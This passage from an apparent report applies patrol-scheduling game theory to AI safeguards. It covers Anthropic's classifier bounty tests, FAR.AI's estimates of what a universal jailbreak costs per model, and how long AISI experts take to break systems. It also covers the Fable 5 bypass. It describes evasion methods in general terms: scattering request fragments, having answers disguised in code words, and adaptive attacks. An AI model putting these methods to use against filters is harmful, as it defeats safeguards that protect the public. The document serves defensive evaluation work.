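| Twice a week | Hake in any form | −7.0 | 9.5 |

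Unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones (p = 0.036). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that frequent inspections backfired by giving vendors more chances to learn. This is plausible, but the difference between one visit a week and two could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Hake sales also fell steeply in markets that no inspector visited, so all these estimates compare one decline with another.

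Vendors evaded inspectors in two main ways. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Many vendors told the shoppers that the "frozen" hake was really fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls with one.

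In the inspected groups, 7.2% of vendors sold hake as "frozen" and 3.2% sold it from hiding places. The shoppers found neither practice among uninspected groups more than 10 kilometers from an inspected one. Among stalls still selling hake in inspected areas, the share using one of these tactics rose to nearly 70% by the end of the month. After a fourth inspection, almost every vendor who still sold hake was hiding it or calling it frozen.

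Vendors could also exploit a predictable schedule by selling on days when inspectors didn't usually come. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets that inspectors hadn't visited and on weekdays when they hadn't come. But Sernapesca's staff chose which markets in each group to inspect, so the inspected markets may have differed from the others in other ways. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak registered the trial before they finished collecting data, but they hadn't specified these tests of learning in advance.

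Unpredictable inspections required inspectors to be on call for longer. The information campaign used letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by about 13 points on its own and was almost as cost-effective as inspections. Vendors didn't respond by hiding fish, because customers had become less willing to buy. The government later expanded the campaign.

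### Schedules that anticipate the adversary

Both trials compared simple schedules that researchers had chosen in advance. Some security agencies in the United States instead use software that calculates how often to guard each place by solving a Stackelberg security game. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) explains that handmade schedules take a lot of work and tend to become predictable, because people are bad at making random choices.

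Rolling a die avoids predictable patterns, but the defender still has to choose the odds. Suppose the two-channel game had a third channel, C, where the defender loses 1 if an attack goes unchecked. If the defender checks each channel a third of the time, the adversary attacks A and the defender loses 2.67 on average. Checking the channels in proportion to their value, with A four times as often as C, reduces the loss to 1.71. Never checking C and keeping the original odds of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B reduces it further, to 1.33. The adversary can't increase that loss by attacking C, which is worth only 1.

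Another approach is to send patrols where attacks have been most frequent. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, this means the defender is always reacting to past attacks, while an intelligent adversary can move elsewhere after the schedule changes.

The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to randomize checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog teams inside the terminals. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker with different aims, weights each type by how likely it is, and calculates the best probabilities for the random schedule, assuming every type knows them. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) note in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that officers can occasionally adjust or override the schedule to suit local conditions. If officers always override it for the same reason, such as bad weather,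 they could make it predictable again.

A related program, IRIS, assigns federal air marshals to international flights. This is harder because marshals must fly out and back, and each is available only at certain times and places. There are also over 17 trillion ways to put 10 marshals on 100 flights, even without these constraints. IRIS works with one coverage probability per flight to avoid listing every schedule, and then has to find a set of schedules that produces those probabilities.

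In one of Ordóñez and colleagues' examples, the attacker gains 30 from an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. Full deterrence would require guarding the target more than 75% of the time, because the attacker would otherwise gain on average. An agency with few marshals can't guard every flight that often, but it can avoid leaving a valuable flight much easier to attack than the others. The model assumes that the attacker always attacks something.

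The US Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, in the Port of Boston since April 2011. It tells each boat crew when to start, which parts of the port to visit and what to do there. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, first tried to treat every possible target as a separate stop, but they would have needed travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and would have micromanaged the crews. They therefore grouped nearby targets into areas, with a choice of quicker or more thorough activities in each.

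PROTECT starts from all the round trips that a boat can complete in the available time. It combines trips that give the same protection, such as two that cover the same areas equally well in a different order, and drops any trip that gives less protection than another. It then calculates how often to use each remaining option and draws the actual patrols at random according to those frequencies. Risk analysts under contract estimated the deaths and economic damage that an attack on each target would cause. The first version assumed a zero-sum game for simplicity, whereas ARMOR and IRIS allow for an attacker who would welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

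Kim and colleagues list wildlife and fisheries protection and traffic enforcement among the later uses of security games. PAWS, a wildlife protection program, plans routes for rangers looking for poachers and their snares. Researchers have also designed randomized schedules for fare inspectors on trains, a problem much like that of the tram company with its one inspector.

### Adversaries who don't always choose the best target

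ARMOR and IRIS assume that attackers always choose the target that is best for them. PROTECT was the first security system in real use to replace this assumption with a quantal response model, in which people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. If U<sub>a</sub>(i) is the adversary's expected payoff from attacking target i, the probability of an attack on that target is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_a(j)}}$$

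The number λ measures how reliably the adversary picks the better option. At λ = 0 the adversary chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

In the modified channel game, where the adversary values both channels equally, checking A just over half the time is enough to send a perfect adversary through B. But if λ is 5 and the defender checks A 51% of the time, the adversary still attacks A 47.5% of the time, and the defender loses 1.47 on average. At that λ, the defender does best by checking A about 62% of the time, which reduces the average loss to 1.30.

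The extra checks address the fragility that Bulinski and colleagues identified. The defender can use the model to calculate how far to move from the tie, but the answer depends on λ. For example, if the adversary chose completely at random, the defender should always check A.

An and colleagues adopted quantal response because earlier behavioral research had found it a promising description of how people choose. They cite 2011 work by Rong Yang and colleagues that tested the model in security games with people playing the attacker. An and colleagues ran simulations with errors in the payoffs, in what the attacker observed and in how crews carried out the patrols. Schedules based on quantal response performed much better under these conditions than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The simulations show that the schedules tolerate certain mistakes, but they don't show that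 real terrorists make those mistakes.

The trials in India and Chile also suggest that people don't respond perfectly, at least at first. Drivers apparently avoided a second road that the police weren't checking, and vendors took several inspections to adopt their tactics widely. In the Rajasthan model, drivers make mistakes mainly because they don't know the schedule, so their choices improve with experience, which a fixed value of λ doesn't capture. A defender who relies on an adversary's mistakes may therefore need to keep checking whether the adversary still makes them.

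Someone playing an experimental game also has little reason to think as hard as someone who spends months planning a single attack. An attacker with an automated search might come close to a best response without any insight, by trying hundreds of options and keeping the best. The older assumption that attackers choose perfectly may be more realistic for such an attacker.

### Measuring attacks that don't happen

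An attack that a patrol deters leaves no record, and attacks on ports and airports are rare. If a port would otherwise be attacked once every 50 years on average, and better patrols halve that risk, its chance of going four years without an attack rises from 92% to 96%. Four years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the patrols work.

In other evaluations of the Coast Guard's PROTECT system, An and colleagues compared its schedules with ones made by people, and a team of mock attackers compared patrols from before and after its adoption. According to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success. Mock attackers can judge whether a patrol looks harder to predict, but not whether a real attacker would have watched the patrols at all. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that some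 attackers may not bother, especially if watching is expensive and the security measures are hard to see.

The Boston test also did not include a comparable port without the program. Defense Media Network reports that the Coast Guard and its partners considered every port in the United States as a test site and chose Boston for its fairly simple geography and its mix of important infrastructure. Results from a port with simpler geography may not carry over to a more complicated one such as New York, where the Coast Guard tested the program next.

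Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million, and mention the air marshals, the Coast Guard and the Los Angeles airport. They attribute the figure to two benefit-cost analyses from 2020, one by Scott Farrow and Detlof von Winterfeldt and the other by a larger group led by von Winterfeldt. Such analyses have to estimate what an agency would have spent or lost without the program, so their results depend heavily on those assumptions. Farrow and von Winterfeldt's title refers to technologies that cut costs as well as those that improve security, and the other paper applies its method to the Coast Guard. The $100 million is therefore an estimate of economic value, not a count of prevented attacks, and Kim and colleagues don't divide it among the three agencies. Milind Tambe, one of Kim's co-authors, helped develop all three systems.

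Rangers and ticket inspectors deal with much more frequent offenses, so they can at least count the snares or ticketless passengers they find. But these counts are hard to interpret. If rangers find more snares after adopting a new schedule, they may be searching in better places, or poachers may be setting more. If they find fewer, poachers may have given up or moved.

The Rajasthan trial shows how misleading such counts can be. Accidents fell by about a third in the areas with rotating checkpoints, even though the number of drunk drivers caught there held steady, which could have suggested that nobody was deterred. In the areas with fixed checkpoints, accidents didn't clearly fall, but the police caught fewer drunk drivers each week, which could easily have been mistaken for successful deterrence. In Chile, an official who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated how much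 the inspections achieved.

Both trials had control groups, and both avoided this problem by measuring harm separately from enforcement, using accident records in India and undercover shoppers in Chile. The Indian trial covered 223 police stations, but the estimated reduction in deaths under rotating checkpoints still wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). A single port could not produce comparable evidence about terrorism.

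### From patrols to AI filters

An AI company that counts only blocked requests has the same problem as the police in Rajasthan. If its filter blocks fewer harmful requests each week, adversaries may have lost interest or found wordings that the filter misses. The company can better tell which by sending undercover testers, as Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak did, or by having people review a random sample of the requests the filter allowed.

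The benefits of unpredictable timing carry over less well to AI filters. Drivers and fish sellers could exploit a fixed schedule because the police and inspectors were absent most of the time. A filter that checks every request leaves no such gaps, so its adversaries have to disguise what they want, as the vendors did with their "frozen" hake. An inspector who tends to accept frozen fish will probably accept it on an unscheduled visit too. To stop that tactic, Sernapesca would have had to change how its inspectors treated frozen hake. The equivalent for an AI company is retraining the filter or rewriting its rules.

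Someone attacking an AI safeguard also loses much less from a failed attempt than a drunk driver does from being caught. At a station that rotated two checkpoints a week among three roads, each road had a checkpoint on about 10% of nights. Police stopped about 13% of passing vehicles, so a drunk driver would have had roughly a 1% chance of being stopped on an evening trip if police chose vehicles at random. Officers may have been better than random at spotting drunk drivers, but the risk was probably still small. Even so, rotating checkpoints substantially reduced accidents. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, this is because drivers very strongly dislike meeting the police, although the estimate of how strongly is imprecise.

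A filter that stopped 1% of harmful requests would be nearly useless, because someone it blocked could send the request again. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran against AI defenses could make up to 800 attempts per scenario without penalty. A drunk driver making one trip a night would need more than two years to test the police that many times, and would risk a fine on each trip. Closing an account is an AI company's closest equivalent to impounding a car, but it deters people only if they can't easily open another account.

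Banerjee and colleagues say their method works best when people choose among a fairly small set of options. Drivers in rural Rajasthan had three main roads to consider. The researchers say the method would be harder to apply in a city where crime could move to dozens of places. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's filter can reword a request in countless ways, so the company can't list the options and assign odds to each.

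Human oversight of AI systems is more like patrols. The auditors in Kim and colleagues' proposal can recheck only some of the training data, just as police can check only some roads. A worker who submits corrupted examples may lose their job if caught, and can't privately test the auditing policy thousands of times.

A company could run a trial like the one in Chile to test whether unpredictable rechecks work better than predictable ones. It could recheck some workers' judgments on a predictable schedule and others' at random, then have a separate team review a sample of the work that neither schedule covered. As in Chile, the auditors shouldn't know they are part of a study. Malicious workers may be too rare to show up in a small trial, but the company could learn a good deal from how often ordinary workers cut corners when they don't expect anyone to look.

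## Paid attacks and cost tests on commercial AI safeguards

A company can pay people to attack its AI safeguards before real adversaries do, a practice known as red-teaming. This gives the company some of the benefit of moving second, because it can see how people attack a safeguard and then change the safeguard in response. Paid attacks also help measure how much time or money it takes to get past a safeguard, a question Nasr and colleagues set aside when they gave their laboratory attacks ample computing power.

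### Two tests of Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check the user's request and the model's answer separately. Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

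Anthropic then developed a version that needed less computing power. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model protected by the classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, none of them before the sixth day, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 people who got past at least one question had spent a combined 3,700 hours or so.

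The two results don't show that the prototype was stronger. If people find universal jailbreaks at random times, averaging one per 3,700 hours, they have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real adversary would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers once it found a weakness.

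### A new version based on successful attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers hid a harmful request by scattering pieces of it through a longer text. Others made the model disguise its answer with code words, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request.

Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. This made disguised answers easier to recognize but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The cheaper classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

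In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening, using a simple formula to estimate from the main model's internal activity how harmful an exchange is. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

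The second check combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's. On earlier jailbreaks, a similar combination missed fewer than either did alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. By contrast, the random mixtures of image classifiers described earlier often failed because their members shared weaknesses.

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to attack successive versions of its safeguards. The table shows the number of high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

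| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, compared with the old pair | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

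Four of the jailbreaks against the old pair worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours developing them. One jailbreak against the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, after 100 hours. No one in the paid program found a jailbreak that worked on all eight against either of the last two versions. The high-risk jailbreaks against the third version took an average of 33 hours, and the only high-risk jailbreak against the final version took 30. Testers spent a total of about 1,736 hours on the final version.

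According to Anthropic, the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4 and refuses 87% less often than the original system. The table shows a smaller drop because its first row describes a later rebuild of the old pair, which already refused much less often than the original.

The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for better protection. If the final version had been no better than the old pair of classifiers, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts. Assuming such discoveries are random, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also changed between versions. Anthropic protected different Claude models, replaced half the questions and offered larger rewards for universal jailbreaks. It also gave later testers sample questions with grading criteria, which probably helped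 them.

Expert testers outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks against the third version that the program missed, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the adversary. Two attacks of the type that worked against the old classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% for one attack and 49% for the other. Cunningham and colleagues worry that adversaries will find other attacks that do less damage to the answers.

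### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Anthropic's tests compare versions of its own system. To compare companies, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on models from four of them and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. Their *AI Security Leaderboard* is a project of FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because companies often block the exact prompts that circulate publicly. Some techniques present a harmful request in a misleading context, while others disguise its wording or ask for more detail afterwards. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

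Timm and colleagues tested each combination in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in an area, and then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. They tested those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that area, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

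| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost per universal jailbreak is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, the search cost about $3,700 and found 63, an average of $58 for a jailbreak that works in at least one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for hacking alone. It overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area, because neither search found any universal jailbreak for biology on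 Grok 4.5.

The $24 figure also depends heavily on the method. Timm and colleagues made a second estimate that includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and gives near-duplicates less weight than separate discoveries. This estimate puts the cost of a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $206. Hacking goes from the cheapest to the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok was vulnerable. The ranking of the models stays the same.

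The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimated minimum, because none of the combinations tested on them worked. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of all combinations work, so a random search would need over 300 tries on average. The estimate depends partly on how many combinations FAR.AI tested, and it would rise if FAR.AI tested more and those also failed. The same minimum applies to biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

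The automated grading may have made jailbreaks look rarer than they were. In a check against human judgments, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, too low to count as universal. These errors probably don't explain the difference between companies, though. Human reviewers checked 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreaks that the grader had missed.

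The cost differences matter because an adversary can choose which model to attack. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the adversary can try Grok 4.5, much as the adversary in the two-channel game uses whichever channel is easier. Fable 5's safeguards then mainly prevent misuse of capabilities that the easier-to-attack models lack.

These results are from June and July 2026. Newer models don't necessarily have better safeguards. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology weaknesses that the expert combinations exposed in Grok 4.3, but it was about as vulnerable or more vulnerable in the other areas. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had suspended it and brought it back with a new hacking filter, so the result doesn't apply to the earlier version, whose safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

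OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests with hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol also has separate classifiers that may block many of the requests it doesn't refuse, which could explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for it despite its 59% refusal rate.

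### Skilled attackers

Random search is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, without tailoring the combinations to any particular model. A skilled attacker who did tailor them might need to test only one or two.

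The expert's combinations were also static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well against the strongest safeguards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with tests of 7,826 harmful requests and four types of automated attack on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while static disguises almost never worked.

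So a skilled attacker might find a jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for much less than $14,000. But Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Their prices cover only the use of the AI models, not the attacker's time or the risk that a company will close the account.

They also didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help someone cause harm. Cunningham and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy that might make some of the jailbreaks less useful, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable.

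### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that tests advanced AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first on biology questions in 10 minutes, using a publicly known technique. The second took them over seven hours, and they had to develop a new technique. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

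Safeguards improved partly because companies added more layers of protection and put more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. More capable models did not automatically have better safeguards. In a public contest, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

Progress has also been uneven between subjects. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that biological misuse took five hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful material. Some companies have built extra classifiers for biology, and AISI notes that subjects with fewer legitimate uses can be easier to protect.

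The latest published time for breaking a safeguard is about six hours, which AISI's team needed to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). This appears to be the test of GPT-5.5 described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including ones where the model acted as an agent over several steps.

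Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies mentions for material outside biology, which suggests that protection against hacking has improved. But the models and requests were different, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak with either its random or its expert combinations. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, and FAR.AI and AISI used different requests. Even so, a model can resist 1,500 static attacks and still be vulnerable to a few experts who adapt. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of one expert's work would cost $1,200, not counting computing.

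Expert time may become a less useful measure as attacks become more automated. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Experts can take a long time to develop such a method but may need very little time to reuse it.

### How paid tests differ from real attacks

The prizes in Anthropic's tests were small compared with the work involved. The public test paid the 339 more successful participants about $15 per hour spent. If one person had won the $15,000 prize in the earlier test, it would have amounted to at most $5 per hour of participants' work. Many people were probably motivated by curiosity or reputation, and some skilled professionals may have stayed away because they could earn more elsewhere. A criminal group that expected to make millions from a jailbreak would have reason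 to search much longer. But it might lack the necessary skills, and AISI expects that a novice would need far more time than its experts.

Government testers can also have access that criminals don't. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its biology safeguards to test, along with models that had some protections removed. It also let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also tested several early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They found flaws before and after release, which Anthropic says helped it strengthen its safeguards. This access helps companies find flaws quickly, but the time testers need may underestimate how long a criminal would take.

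Companies often decide what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic chose the questions in its tests and the level of detail required, and OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that AISI used for GPT-5.5. Requiring a universal jailbreak also demands more than some adversaries need. The high-risk jailbreak against Anthropic's final classifiers would be enough for someone who wanted an answer to one of the questions it unlocked.

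Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which it has been developing with partners in Project Glasswing. Unlike FAR.AI's prices, such a scale could distinguish a cheap jailbreak that reveals little from an equally cheap one that gives serious help with an attack.

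### Comparing the cost with the benefit

Whether a high cost deters an adversary depends on how much the jailbreak is worth to them, which depends on how long it keeps working. If a jailbreak is worth $1,000 a day, one that costs $14,200 has to last more than two weeks to pay off, while one that costs $58 pays off in less than an hour and a half.

Adversaries can also share the cost. If 1,000 people split $14,200, each pays about $14, and anyone who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing. AISI's experts needed only 10 minutes for the first system because someone else had already published the technique. But publication also helps the company, which can find the jailbreak and start working on a fix.

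If experts need seven hours to find each jailbreak and the company needs 24 hours to notice and repair it, the earlier formula implies that the system is exposed 77% of the time. With a 10-minute search, it is exposed 99% of the time. The seven-hour search takes about 40 times as long, but the company would still have to notice and repair each jailbreak within an hour and 45 minutes to reduce the exposure to 20%.

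The jailbreak that beat Anthropic's exchange classifier on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. The earlier example used the same search time, and a one-day repair left the system exposed 19% of the time. If several teams searched separately, Anthropic would usually have less time before the next jailbreak.

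## What happened when safeguards in service were bypassed

Anthropic did not change its classifiers during its week-long public jailbreaking test. But when someone bypasses a safeguard that customers already depend on, the company can repair it or withdraw the product, and customers and governments can respond too. All of this happened within a month of Claude Fable 5's release.

### From release to repair

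On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for selected partners only, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers). The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic said in its launch post that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, but aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

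Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, covered even the company's foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

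The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic says that the information the model may give when the classifier fails isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, and in the *Rapid Response* experiments, retrained filters did somewhat worse on variants they hadn't seen.

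After the repair, more of honest users' coding requests were blocked, though Anthropic gives no figure, and these users had no access to the model while it was suspended. The suspension also prevented anyone from using the jailbreak during the repair, unlike in the simple cycle of breaks and repairs. The public version was exposed for about three days at most.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic considers the bypass minor because it gave an attacker nothing new. In the company's tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. On the day of the order, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company argued that the government would stop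 essentially all new releases of leading models if it applied that standard to everyone.

The government explained its reasons less fully in public. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the order to national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities, and notes that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this type of use. Such a failure can be worrying even if the first results are harmless, because someone might achieve more with the same technique. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows only that the examples in the report weren't dangerous.

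According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, including the filter that Amazon had bypassed, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." As part of the resolution, Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity.

Security expert Bruce Schneier was less impressed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of a more dangerous model and notes how quickly its restriction failed. Anthropic had predicted that people would find some jailbreaks, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much a first, narrow break matters.

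Anthropic later stopped trying to prevent most of what the technique did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, announces that the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. This fits the company's claim that the behavior was low-risk. The exploit code is harder to dismiss as low-risk, because Anthropic's July list of high-risk activities includes developing exploits.

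### How a safety margin absorbs small breaks

That list divides requests related to hacking into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also part of security professionals' normal work. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging. Anthropic wants to block everything in the first two categories. As a safety margin, it also blocks a large fraction of the third and some of the fourth.

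Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and every dangerous request normally scores at least 70. If the filter blocks scores of 70 and above, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 5 points lets some dangerous requests through. If it blocks scores of 50 and above, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would normally score between 50 and 55. The adversary then has to lower scores by more than 20 points to get a dangerous request through, and the company may notice weaker jailbreaks first and retrain the filter.

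The adversary still moves second, but their best response now does less harm. This resembles the advice in security games to move slightly away from a tie. But the filter also blocks every honest request between 50 and 70, whether or not anyone is attacking. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions.

A safety margin doesn't help much against a jailbreak that completely disguises a request. If a request that should score 90 scores 10, it passes whether the cutoff is 70 or 50. Anthropic acknowledges that even some narrow jailbreaks can elicit specific harmful behaviors.

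A wide margin also lets the company release a model before it has worked out exactly where the boundary should be. Anthropic says perfecting the biology filter first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. People with ordinary biology questions had to use a weaker model until the August update, while everyone else could use the new one.

More capable models may need wider margins. Anthropic widened the hacking margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both could happen if the classifier has become more accurate. However, the system card defines a false positive as a use the classifier isn't intended to block, so the figure may leave out some harmless requests that the classifier blocks deliberately.

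### Deciding how fast to respond

A company that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. To help with this, Anthropic is developing a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale adds up scores on four axes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

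| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

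The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak would take a long time to fix, or if someone could combine it with another.

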